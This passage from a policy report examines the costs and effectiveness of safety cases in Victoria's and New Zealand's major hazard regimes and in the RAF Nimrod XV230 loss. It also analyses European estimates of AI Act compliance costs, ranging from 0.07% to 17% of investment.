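WorkSafe's assessors often asked operators to explain passages that were unclear or seemed incomplete, and the replies commonly ran to more than ten substantial documents. Sometimes the assessors ended up making the operator's argument themselves while trying to understand it. Inspectors then visited the site to check that the safety case was true. They generally found the engineering controls in place, but the systems that relied on people were not working well because staff training had fallen behind the writing of the safety case. Assessing a large facility could take up to 800 hours, though the time generally depended more on the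 quality of the safety case than on the complexity of the site.

Cooke, Sinclair and Sheers (2004) report in *Post Licensing Oversight and Inspection of Major Hazard Facilities* that WorkSafe had issued 37 licences and refused two by mid-2003. Most licences ran for the full term without conditions. WorkSafe gave some operators shorter licences (the shortest was 18 months) or special conditions because it had doubts about the maturity of their safety systems or about their incident records.

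Many operators still had gaps to close after they got a licence. At each site, inspectors checked a sample of physical controls and parts of the safety management system. At the eight petroleum sites, 97% of the sampled controls were fully in place and 77% of the sampled parts of the management system worked fully. At seven utilities, a group that includes gas depots and water treatment plants, the figures were 78% and 38%. An estimate that counts only the cost of closing gaps before licensing would therefore be too low, especially for weaker operators.

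### Complaints about feedback and guidance

Operators were frustrated that WorkSafe monitored their progress but would not comment on drafts. WorkSafe replied that it could not judge a safety case until most of it existed, and that approving early sections might discourage an operator from revising them later. It also did not want to advise the industry as a consultant and then assess its own advice. As a compromise, its staff visited each site to review a "vertical slice" of the unfinished case, following a few hazards from identification to controls. Operators liked these pilot reviews and made immediate changes, but wanted them earlier than the planned 6 to 12 months before submission.

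Operators also wanted to know what standard they had to meet to get a licence. WorkSafe said it could not define the standard in advance, and it finished its assessment framework too late to help operators write their safety cases. Cooke and Sheers acknowledge that much of the guidance should have come out a year earlier. The delay probably raised operators' costs, as late guidance did afterwards in the offshore industry.

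Another complaint was duplication. The fire, gas, electrical and environmental regulators all took part in the assessments but did not reduce their own requirements. The industry asked for one document that would satisfy all of them, but did not have one by 2003.

### The cost fifteen years later

Neither conference paper reports what an operator spent. The best figures come from 2015, when Victoria had to renew its regulations and the consultancy Deloitte Access Economics interviewed employers about their costs. The impact statement puts the average cost at A$263,859 a year for each business with a major hazard facility. It gives no figure per facility, but Deloitte Access Economics' *Technical Appendix to Regulatory Impact Statement for proposed Occupational Health and Safety* (2016) multiplies almost the same amount by the state's 38 sites to get a total of A$10 million.

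Applying Deloitte's percentages to the average gives this approximate breakdown:

| Requirement | Share | A$ per year |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing major hazards | 26% | 69,000 |
| Safety case | 24% | 63,000 |
| Safety management system | 21% | 55,000 |
| Licensing and registration | 18% | 47,000 |
| Emergency planning | 11% | 29,000 |

The safety case takes a larger share of costs here than the 14% that offshore companies spent preparing theirs. One plausible reason is that by 2015 Victoria's operators had done most of their initial building but still had to update the document. The comparison is rough, though, because the two breakdowns use different categories.

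Deloitte does not split the average into one-off and recurring costs. For the changes the government was proposing, it says it converted all costs to a yearly amount because some businesses do not distinguish between the two types and others do so inconsistently. The figures also do not cover what operators spent between 2000 and 2003, when the weaker ones were building their systems.

Deloitte's average is based on very few businesses, probably six. Deloitte reports asking six businesses about the proposed changes, and its averages for small, medium and large businesses are consistent with its overall average if it interviewed one small operator, two medium ones and three large ones. The business with the highest costs spent A$889,200 a year. Without it, the average falls to about A$139,000.

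This sample is too small to show how cost varies with size. The small operator, with fewer than 20 employees, spent A$145,748 a year, more than either medium-sized one. That is at least A$7,600 per employee, compared with at most A$2,100 on average for the large businesses. This is what one would expect if much of the work is the same for any site, but one company is not enough to establish the pattern. Deloitte concluded that small businesses would see no material impact, but it was referring only to the proposed changes, most of which did not affect the one small operator it consulted.

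The interviews probably also missed the least skilled operators. Deloitte expected the businesses in its wider survey to be larger, better informed and more compliant than average. Less skilled operators might have reported higher costs because they had more problems to fix, or lower costs because they had not fixed them.

### How much did the regulations cause?

Deloitte compares costs with those in a Victoria without the regulations, where employers would still have a general duty to provide a safe workplace. Against this baseline, it attributes only A$1 million of the A$10 million to the regulations, or about A$26,000 per site. The interviewers asked operators only in qualitative terms how their costs divided between the general duty and the regulations. To calculate the split, Deloitte used the average shares that employers in each industry had reported in a web survey, about 12% in manufacturing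 and 5% in transport and warehousing. That survey was open to all employers, most of whom don't have to write a safety case.

For sites that must write a safety case, a share of about a tenth seems too low. Elsewhere in the study, Deloitte attributes licensing and registration costs entirely to the regulations, and for major hazard facilities those costs alone make up about 18% of the total. The regulations also require the safety case, and adding its cost brings the share to 42%, or about A$4.2 million a year (A$111,000 per site). Some companies might have written something similar anyway, but probably not enough to bring the share down to a tenth.

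The choice of cost estimate affects whether the rule appears worthwhile. Deloitte calculates that the regulations pay for themselves if they prevent one death every four years, valuing a life at A$4.3 million. If they cost A$4.2 million a year, they would have to prevent about one death a year. However, this test counts only deaths. Preventing one accident with losses like Longford's A$1.6 billion would cover the full cost of A$10 million a year for 160 years.

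The proposed cuts to paperwork would have saved very little. One proposal let operators send WorkSafe only the changes to a safety case instead of the whole revised document. Of the six businesses, one expected to save money, about A$3,750 a year. Another proposal removed the duty to describe certain policies that the operator already had to include in full. One business said it would still write the descriptions because customers and accreditation bodies wanted them. Deloitte estimated that three such changes together would save the industry about A$55,000 a year, roughly 0.5% of its total cost.

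### New Zealand's tiers and charges

New Zealand introduced a similar regime in 2016 but requires safety cases only from upper-tier sites, which hold larger quantities of hazardous substances. Operators in both tiers must assess their hazards, install controls and test an emergency plan. Upper-tier operators must also submit a safety case for acceptance and revise it at least every five years. Lower-tier operators need only a major accident prevention policy, which they keep available for inspectors and workers but do not have to submit. In 2022 the country had 55 upper-tier and 75 lower-tier facilities, according to the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's *Cost Recovery Impact Statement*.

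Operators pay a yearly levy for inspections and other oversight. It rises with the tier and with the complexity of what happens on the site. Type 1 sites mostly store, repack or distribute substances. Type 3 sites put them through complex processes, such as chemical reactions, and Type 2 covers everything in between. WorkSafe New Zealand, the regulator, lists these levies from 2025:

| NZ$ per year | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
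|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | 14,600 | 17,600 | 19,900 |
| Upper tier | 28,800 | 35,000 | 39,900 |

Upper-tier operators also pay NZ$31,000 for the assessment of a new safety case. Over five years at these rates, a new and complex upper-tier site would pay NZ$230,500 in levies and fees, and a simple lower-tier site NZ$73,000. These are only the regulator's charges. The ministry also asked operators what compliance cost them. MBIE's *Full Cost Recovery for WorkSafe’s Regulatory Functions for Major Hazard Facilities* (2016) concluded that this cost was hard to assess and probably varied greatly with a site's complexity and location.

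In 2016, operators objected mainly to the charges. The first proposal had one rate for each tier, and storage and logistics companies complained that simple sites would subsidise complex ones. Logistics companies said some of them would struggle to pay. Others wanted support from the general levy on all employers. The ministry refused to use the levy, arguing that a business that handles hazardous substances should be able to pay for managing the risk. But it introduced the three levels of complexity, promised a review within five years and gave companies with several sites a 20% discount on each further safety case, because the regulator would save time by having already assessed the company's safety management system.

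### Charging for complexity when skill also matters

The ministry expected specialist inspectors to spend about 35 days assessing a safety case for a simple site and 58 days for a complex one, so it set the new fees at NZ$45,000 to NZ$67,000. When it reviewed the charges in 2022, it found that an assessment cost about NZ$31,000 whatever the type of site. The regulator had collected NZ$988,000 too much, or nearly NZ$17,000 for each of the 59 safety cases it had assessed. Part of the difference arose because inspectors had started visiting the site after the decision instead of before it, which probably moved some of the cost from the fee to the levy.

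According to MBIE, complex sites take more work to assess, but their operators also tend to have more expertise, and the two effects roughly cancel out. This explanation is informed but untested, because the ministry did not measure expertise. It agrees with Cooke and Sheers's experience in Victoria, where the quality of the safety case mattered more than the complexity of the site. Both regulators thus thought that an operator's skill had a large effect on review cost.

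The tier measures how much dangerous material is present, and the type measures what the operator does with it, so neither measures the operator's skill. A warehouse that only stores chemicals pays the lowest levy in its tier, although warehouses were among the operators that struggled most in Victoria. The lower levy reduces what they pay the regulator, but not the larger cost of building a safety management system. Revenue and computing thresholds for AI developers also fail to measure skill.

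If a regulator charges by the hour, a more skilled operator can pay less because its safety case takes less time to assess. MBIE's 2016 comparison lists Victoria's charge for processing a licence application as about NZ$95 an hour, up to NZ$67,000. At that rate, an operator whose safety case took 100 hours to assess would pay NZ$9,500, and one whose case took 500 hours would pay NZ$47,500. Under New Zealand's flat fee both would pay NZ$31,000, so the better-prepared operator would subsidise the other. MBIE ruled out hourly charging because it would be expensive to administer and operators would not know their bills in advance. An operator with weak risk management would face the most uncertainty, because it is the least likely to foresee how many questions its safety case will raise.

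## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case without the risk management behind it

In the North Sea and in Victoria, regulators read the safety cases and sent questions back to the weaker operators. When Britain's Ministry of Defence bought a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, its independent adviser approved the work without reading the reports. The safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, but failed to deal with the fire hazard that killed 14 people in 2006. A small bill for a safety case can therefore mean either that an organisation already manages its risks well or that it has hardly begun to do so.

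Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, entered service with the Royal Air Force (RAF) in 1969. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in mid-air, and exploded before the crew could land. The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for aviation cases, to investigate the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had reached a hot-air duct low in the fuselage, most likely after overflowing during the refuelling.

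Engineers had fitted the duct in about 1969, a cooling system connected to it in about 1979, and the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Quite possibly no part of the aircraft broke that day, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator Britain set up after the review. If so, the aircraft caught fire while working as designed, and someone could have foreseen the fire only by examining how its systems fitted together, which a safety case is supposed to require.

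### Who wrote it and who checked it

Regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, but work on the Nimrod's safety case had started the year before. The ministry's Nimrod project team gave the first two phases to BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had designed and modified the aircraft, and did the third phase itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, criticises the project team, BAE Systems and QinetiQ.

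BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", many with only a vague recommendation for further work, and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, H73, was in both groups. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and Haddon-Cave found that it had deliberately concealed how many hazards remained. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company accepted full responsibility for failing to apply its own procedures properly.

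The project team could have found the gaps by reading the reports carefully. But it had put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision, and it signed off BAE Systems' work. In the third phase, the team had to judge the outstanding hazards itself. It rated H73 "tolerable", though Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical handover meeting and then gave its approval.

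Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had helped to write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. These were the people most likely to notice mistakes in it. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to the safety case.

The Military Aviation Authority lists errors in the safety case that an experienced Nimrod engineer would probably have spotted. The safety case described the bay where the fire started as having a fire detection and suppression system, but the bay had neither. According to the safety case, the duct was used only while the engines were starting, but crews routinely used it throughout a flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but the fleet had about 30 such leaks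 in 1988 and was having one a fortnight by 2006.

Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they thought they were writing down something they already knew. They were also under pressure to save money. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and a former senior RAF officer told the review that by 2004 managing budgets had replaced ensuring airworthiness as the way to get ahead.

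### A price that left out the repairs

The safety case cost £400,000, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an account by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. That fits Haddon-Cave's recollection that the manufacturer charged "several hundred thousand pounds", though the figure probably leaves out the ministry's own staff time. A decade earlier, offshore companies had paid only a little more, on average, to prepare a safety case for an existing installation, so the price alone gave no reason to suspect that the work was bad.

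Offshore, however, preparation led to remedial work that cost nearly six times as much as the preparation itself. For the Nimrod, some of the most important measures came only after the accident. In its response to the review, the Ministry of Defence said it had stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air and introduced more thorough inspections. With a competent safety case, the RAF would have faced expenses and restrictions of this kind while XV230 was still flying. At the value HSE put on a death in 2003, the 14 deaths amount to £18.7 million, about 47 times the price of the document, not counting the loss of the aircraft.

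The ministry paid for the documentation but not for much of the gap closing. In the invented example of two AI developers, if Developer B skipped its $15 million of gap closing and its delay shrank to match Developer A's, its incremental cost would fall from $23 million to $4 million, the same as that of the well-run Developer A. A survey of compliance costs would then make the two look equally efficient.

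This can happen because an organisation needs some expertise of its own to buy expertise from others. Haddon-Cave criticised the project team for failing to act as an "intelligent customer", one that understands the subject well enough to judge what it has bought. Offshore companies that contracted out their risk assessments ran the same risk, and so would an AI developer with little risk management of its own. Hiring a large and experienced contractor does not protect the customer if the contractor is inattentive too. BAE Systems, the Nimrod contractor, reported about 105,000 employees and more than $34.4 billion in sales for 2008 (BAE Systems, 2009).

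The Nimrod crash shows that a bought safety case can hide missing risk management, but one crash cannot show how often that happens. Investigators examined this safety case so closely because the aircraft had crashed. Other aircraft may have had equally careless safety cases and flown safely until they retired. Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. His judgement is well informed, but nobody can test it.

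### Haddon-Cave's "risk cases"

Haddon-Cave thought many military safety cases were too expensive as well as too weak. Consultants wrote long, repetitive documents, sometimes to justify their invoices, and the cost was out of proportion to the risks. Some consultants had never visited the type of aircraft or vehicle they were describing. The documents gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process but not whether the argument was sound. An organisation can therefore spend too much on documentation while spending too little on closing gaps.

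He recommended keeping the safety case but having the military write and maintain it in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the equipment. Each type of aircraft would have one concise case covering its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. He wanted to rename it a "risk case", so that authors would stop assuming the equipment was safe, and to define it in one sentence: "A Risk Case is reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP." He summarised the qualities he wanted in the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

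These changes would probably lower the documentation cost, since a shorter document takes less time to write and small in-house teams proved cheaper than consultants in the offshore industry. But they would also replace consultants' fees with staff time, which a survey can easily miss, and take pilots and mechanics away from other work. An organisation without specialists would have to recruit some first, and its total costs could well rise because it would be paying for risk management it had not paid for before.

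Writing the case in-house doesn't remove the assumption that the system is safe. BAE Systems was outside the RAF but had succeeded the companies that built the aircraft, and it still missed the danger. An AI developer's own staff would know the model better than any consultant, but they might also be more confident in it. Haddon-Cave's other safeguard is a competent sceptic. He endorsed an article by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who warned that a safety case regime needs people skilled at challenging arguments as well as making them. Hiring a reviewer evidently doesn't guarantee that scrutiny, since the ministry had hired an independent adviser.

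Reform took a long time to change practice. Britain created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, and a study it commissioned on making safety cases more effective appeared in 2016. The authority reports that its audits found people still had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a sound safety case. Too often, the document was a collection of evidence with no argument connecting it. The authority had legal powers, a detailed diagnosis and a well-publicised disaster to point to, which suggests that good guidance alone won't fix the problem quickly.

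### Was the method at fault?

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), is the best-known critic of safety cases. She mainly objects that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team that has to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons to think so. The reviewer then starts from the team's argument. The safety researcher Andrew Rae wrote in an email discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), that the regulator ends up following the presenters' mindset instead of acting as their adversary.

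Much of the Nimrod story fits this account. The people who prepared the safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe and wrote that a fire suppression system existed where there was none. Anyone who believed them had less reason to think further about fire, so the safety case may have been worse than having none. Haddon-Cave similarly complained that military safety cases in general were self-fulfilling prophecies.

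In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson also says that safety work often wastes money, partly because it starts too late and concentrates on compliance. The Nimrod's safety case came more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service, when changing the design would have been difficult. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the Nimrod to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and have little time left to make anything safer. Where specialists are scarce, documentation can therefore take their time away from the risk management it is supposed to describe.

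Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) presents it as the starkest example of poor use of a sound method, but acknowledges that ineffective safety cases are much more common than good ones. Haddon-Cave still called the method "invaluable" eight years after his review. He also pointed out that the complaints predated the Nimrod's loss. Lord Cullen, whose Piper Alpha report had brought safety cases to the North Sea, heard similar complaints about railway safety cases when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove train crash: they were bureaucratic, consultants wrote them, and auditors chased paper trails.

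Others doubt that the bias is unique to safety cases. In the same email discussion, Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked why the people who certify civil aircraft, under a different system, don't suffer from it too. A participant in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), knew companies that presented the same arguments about the same equipment to both kinds of assessor, and saw no systematic difference in how the assessors worked. This is one person's experience, but it bears on Leveson's claim that the bias is worse with safety cases than it would be under specific rules.

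Critics and defenders of safety cases both seem partly right. Confirmation bias is a good explanation for the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", but it cannot explain why QinetiQ approved reports it had not read, a failure that would have made a checklist ineffective too. Blaming poor execution is still a limited defence of the method. If most safety cases are poor even after decades of practice, a government that requires them from AI developers should expect mostly poor ones and budget for reviewers who can reject them. According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), critics have also objected that the method's value depends on the culture of regulation, and the Nimrod case supports that objection.

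### Evidence that safety cases reduce harm

There is very little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins examined the question in 2020 and noted that supporters claim many benefits, while there are many anecdotes about people doubting that the work justifies its "substantial cost". They reject some objections, such as the claim that developers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project, but they take confirmation bias seriously. They add that nobody has established whether most other safety activities work or are worth the cost either. The lack of proof is therefore a weak reason to prefer some other rule, but it does make confident estimates of the benefits hard to trust.

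Official support for safety cases doesn't supply the missing evidence. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* calls them accepted best practice in Britain's safety-critical industries, which shows only that experts favour them. Guidance from the Ministry of Defence claims that safety cases, efficient safety management and a robust safety culture reduce costs over a system's whole life. Even if that is true, the claim is about all three together, and the Nimrod had only the safety case. North Sea companies calculated a more specific benefit, a 70% fall in expected deaths, but the Nimrod's leak rate shows how wrong such numbers can be.

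Counting accidents would be better, but major accidents are too rare for the count to show whether a rule works. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average, and a new rule has no effect. Over the next 20 years there is still about a 41% chance of one accident or none, and supporters of the rule could easily mistake that for success. A disaster that prompts a rule can also prompt safety spending separate from the rule, as Piper Alpha did.

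Researchers could more easily test the review process by planting known errors in the description of a system, giving some reviewers a safety case and others a completed checklist, and counting how many errors each group found. This would test Leveson's claim directly, though it would not measure lives saved, and it would cost a small fraction of what a requirement would.

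## European estimates: why they run from 0.07% to 17%

For AI, most cost figures are forecasts, and two European ones are the lowest and highest. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, estimated that draft EU rules would cost the developer of a very large model 0.07% of its investment in that model. Two years earlier, researchers working for the European Commission had estimated 17% for a much smaller AI system. The 0.07% is the larger amount in euros, about €1.4 million compared with about €29,000, because the larger model costs nearly 12,000 times as much to develop. The two groups also made opposite assumptions about whether compliance costs grow with development costs.

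Both groups estimated the cost of complying with rules that require testing, documentation and quality management. A safety case would also need these, so their figures are the nearest European equivalents, although neither group estimated the cost of a safety case.

### The Future Society's estimate

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* appeared in December 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. It covers Article 28b, on foundation models (now usually called general-purpose models), in the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version then under discussion. Article 28b would have required developers to demonstrate that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks, involve independent experts, write technical documentation and set up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for controlling and checking their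 own work. The requirement to demonstrate risk reduction is close to a safety case requirement, although the draft did not ask for a single structured argument.

The Future Society counted three added costs. It began with a model whose training takes 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of the figure it used for GPT-4.

The first cost is €362,500 for internal evaluation, which pays five people for three months. Three are legal and operations staff on €200,000 a year each, and two are red-teamers on €424,906 a year each, the highest salary The Future Society found in a job advertisement.

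External evaluation adds €101,162. The stated assumptions imply that one evaluation costs about €92,000. Of this, €30,000 is a flat fee, about €28,000 pays for ten days of experts' time, and about €34,000, more than a third, pays the developer's own staff for helping the evaluators. The Future Society then adds 10% because it expects one model in ten to fail and need a second evaluation.

Documentation and quality management add another €360,000. The Future Society took these figures from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which gave up to €30,000 for documents and about €330,000 for the quality system. The Future Society seems to have counted the documents twice, because the study behind the assessment had already included them in the €330,000. It also charged the whole quality system to one model, although a developer could reuse it for the next one. Both choices make the estimate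 too high. But it left out the €71,400 a year that the study allowed for upkeep.

The three costs add up to €823,662, which is 1.34% of an investment of about €61 million. The Future Society repeated the calculation for larger models:

| € million per model | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| External evaluation | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
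| Documentation and quality management | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| **Compliance cost** | **0.82** | **0.98** | **1.41** |
| Chips and other hardware | 19.2 | 192.2 | 1,942.4 |
| Staff who build the model | 41.4 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| Electricity | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.7 |
| **Investment** | **60.7** | **234.5** | **1,992.5** |
| **Compliance share** | **1.34%** | **0.42%** | **0.07%** |

Between the first column and the last, the investment grows 33-fold and the compliance cost 1.7-fold. The Future Society assumed that a hundred times as much computing requires about a hundred times as much hardware. It also assumed that internal evaluation takes only a third longer for each tenfold increase in computing, so the same five people work for 5.3 months instead of three. The documentation cost doesn't change. The falling percentage therefore follows from the assumptions. If compliance costs grew in proportion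 to computing, as the hardware does, they would reach €82 million for the largest model, or about 4%.

This is partly reasonable, because a larger model does not need a hundred times as many pages of documentation, and many tests cost about the same to design whatever the size of the model. But the assumption is weakest for the most capable models, where the percentage is lowest. Once a developer can no longer use an inability argument, two extra months for the same five people may not be enough.

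The investment figure is also on the high side because it counts the full price of a chip cluster against a single model. The Future Society justifies this by arguing that capital is the real bottleneck, since cloud companies often lacked clusters big enough to rent out and leading developers bought their own chips. This fairly describes the hurdle a developer faces, but the same chips can train later models and serve customers. If a developer used the cluster for four such models, the share for the largest would rise from 0.07% to about 0.26%, which is still very small.

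### What a failed evaluation would cost

The Future Society assumed that every affected company already had a red team and would add the five evaluators to it. Its estimate also leaves out work such as training a model to filter harmful speech, because companies do that anyway. The estimate therefore applies to a company like Developer A, whose baseline is high. The Future Society counted only six companies with models above 10^24 operations, so the assumption may have been accurate for most of them in 2023. A developer without a red team would have to build one first, and the estimate does not include that cost.

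The Future Society's estimate also leaves out the cost of new safeguards. It expected 90% of the largest models to fail their first external evaluation and all of them to pass the second. A developer would presumably have to fix something between the two, but the only cost of failure in the calculation is the second evaluation.

The estimate leaves out delay for the same reason. An external evaluation of one of the largest models takes three months, so nine out of ten of these models would spend six months in evaluation. At an interest rate of 3.5%, tying up €2 billion for six months costs about €35 million, roughly 25 times the whole compliance estimate. This is not a forecast, because a developer could avoid much of the cost by starting the evaluation during training and using the chips for other work, but it suggests that delay could easily cost more than everything The Future Society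 counted.

The Future Society was also arguing for regulation. It called the costs "negligible" and recommended stricter duties than the negotiators were then considering. Its advocacy is a reason to check its figures, but it published nearly all its inputs, described the work as preliminary and often chose the more expensive assumption, such as San Francisco salaries, which are two or three times European ones.

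One stress test is to replace its staffing assumptions with 50 people working on compliance for a full year at €300,000 each. That is more than 20 times the staff time it allowed for the internal evaluation of the largest model, but the total of €15 million is still only about 0.75% of the €2 billion investment. To reach 17%, the developer would have to employ more than 1,100 people for the year.

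For the model that costs €61 million, however, the same €15 million is about a quarter of the investment. So the finding that compliance is cheap applies much less to a company that spends tens of millions than to one that spends billions. The smaller company might need fewer than 50 people, but it may also have more to build if it starts without a red team.

The Future Society extrapolated the €2 billion from GPT-4 because it knew of no company that had trained a model with 10^26 operations. For GPT-4, it assumed about 25,000 chips at $12,500 each and half of OpenAI's staff costs for 2022. Chip prices and salaries may have changed a good deal since then. A more recent yardstick is the threshold of $1 billion in yearly research spending in Anthropic's 2026 policy proposal. The €15 million in the stress test is about 1.6% of that, at The Future Society's exchange rate. This gives an idea of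 the burden on a company that only just falls within such a law, although the threshold is not a measured development cost. For a company that spends €10 billion, the figure would be 0.15%.

### Where the 17% comes from

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, priced five requirements that the Commission was considering for "high-risk" AI. They listed the tasks each requirement would create, estimated the minutes each task would take and multiplied the time by a wage of €32 an hour. Tasks came to 343 hours, or €10,977. They added €12,800 for a fifth of a full-time employee, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for data, which gave €29,277 a year:

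| Requirement | € per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and accuracy | 10,733 | 37% |
| Human oversight | 7,764 | 27% |
| Documents and record-keeping | 4,390 | 15% |
| Information for users and authorities | 3,627 | 12% |
| Training data | 2,763 | 9% |

As in the offshore industry, testing and controlling the system cost more than describing it. However, the shares are based on the researchers' time estimates rather than accounting records.

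Renda and colleagues got 17.22% by dividing the €29,277 by €170,000, their reference price for a customised AI system. They took that price from online guides that put such systems at $100,000 to $300,000. This percentage compares a yearly cost with a one-off development cost, so a company that ran the same system for several years could pay a larger share of its original price.

Renda and colleagues then assumed that compliance costs rise in proportion to development costs. A system that costs €340,000 counts as two "AI units", so its developer pays twice. This method is convenient for estimating the cost across a market of fairly small systems, but it doesn't suit a frontier model. A €2 billion model would count as about 11,700 units, and its developer would owe €343 million a year, which includes paying staff to read the same rules once for each unit. The Future Society instead assumed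 that compliance costs barely grow with the size of the model. This difference explains most of the gap between 0.07% and 17%.

### Does the 17% apply only to unprepared firms?

Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who helped write the study, later complained that others were misusing the 17% figure. Their *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), published by CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, explains that the figure applies only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements, and that the main costs fall only on high-risk AI systems.

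The first condition describes the calculation correctly, since €29,277 is the cost before deducting what companies do anyway. After that deduction, Renda and colleagues put the average cost in 2025 at €18,629, or 11% of the reference price. For the information technology sector, they halved the €29,277, which brings it to about 8.6% of the reference price.

They assumed those deductions rather than observing them. They ranked industries by how intensively each one uses data, treated this as a sign of preparedness, and assumed that the best-prepared industry would save 50%. On this scale, transport companies saved less than 6% in 2020. Handling a lot of data may well make a company better at keeping records, but it is weak evidence of whether the company tests its systems for dangerous failures. The deduction is a rough guess at risk management maturity, and applying it to AI developers would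 be risky because they all use a great deal of data and may differ widely in how they manage risk.

Readers who missed the condition also had some excuse, because the study says its estimates are representative of what "an average firm" would need to do. An average firm presumably meets some of the requirements already.

The 17% applies only to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk because of how they are used, such as deciding who gets into a school. The study assumed that these make up 10% of AI systems, while the Commission expected 5% to 15%. This share affects the total cost to the economy, but not the 17% for each system covered. The figure is of very little use for estimating the costs of frontier models, which the EU put under separate duties when it adopted the Act.

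The cost could exceed 17%, because that figure excludes certification by an outside body, which the study puts at €16,800 to €23,000 per system. With certification, the cost for an unprepared firm is 27% to 31% of the reference price. The study also excludes outside legal advice and the income a company loses while it waits for a certificate. At a workshop, most experts thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, and The Future Society's salaries work out at three to seven times that. Laurer, Renda and Yeung concentrated on the corrections that lower the figure.

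### The €400,000 quality system

The other figure from the same study, €400,000 for a single company, became well known through Mueller (2021), *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a report for the Center for Data Innovation. Tech Monitor described the Center as part of a pro-industry American think tank, so this figure too reached the public through an organisation with a position on regulation. In the report's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller gives the €400,000 as the upper limit of costs for a typical small or mid-sized enterprise that deployed a high-risk system.

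CEPS replied that the original numbers were up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it, and that Mueller had "probably simply added" the two. But Renda and colleagues also add them in their study, which gives a range of €264,400 to €401,450 for setting up the system, maintaining it for a year and examining one product. The sum is legitimate as long as it is quoted with the study's assumption that the company has 100 employees and no quality system at the start.

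Those numbers come mainly from one person. Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips, estimated what a 100-person company would spend to bring one medical device to the European market. The researchers showed his figures to a workshop, where six of the 11 respondents considered them the most realistic. His figures are informed opinion about medical software, and the €330,000 that The Future Society used for foundation models two years later also comes from them. The highest and lowest European percentages therefore rest partly on the same study.

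The study also estimates how the cost would vary with a company's size and preparation. For smaller companies, Renda and colleagues assumed that half of most set-up costs are fixed and half vary with the number of staff. A company of 50 would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. By the same formula, a company of ten would pay about €177,000 to €252,000, which is at least €17,700 per employee, compared with €2,600 to €4,000 in the company of 100. These figures only illustrate the burden on small firms, because the half-and-half split is an assumption.

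Set-up and product costs for a company of 100 are €193,000 to €330,050 without an existing quality system and €117,750 to €174,800 with one. The study adds €71,400 a year for upkeep in both cases, although it also says that most of this upkeep is indistinguishable from normal practice for a company with an existing system. Counting only the €9,000 annual audit as upkeep brings the prepared company's first-year cost to about €127,000 to €184,000, slightly less than half of the unprepared company's. This agrees with the claim by Buhl and colleagues that weak risk management raises the burden, but the prepared company still has a substantial bill, largely because it pays the same auditors.

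Mueller and the Commission disagreed about whether to count the quality system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), published by the Center's parent organisation, Commission staff had left it out because most companies that make AI systems already have one, so including it would be "misleading". If so, its cost belongs in the baseline. But Renda and colleagues thought that small and medium-sized enterprises, the companies Mueller's figure was about, were less likely to have one. The Commission's argument may therefore fail for the firms with the largest bills, even if it holds for most of the industry.

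### How the conditions disappeared

The 17% figure was soon reported without its conditions. The headline of DataGuidance's *EU*, a news item about the April 2021 study, gave the cost of compliance as 17% of "total AI investment costs", with no mention of high-risk systems or existing practice.

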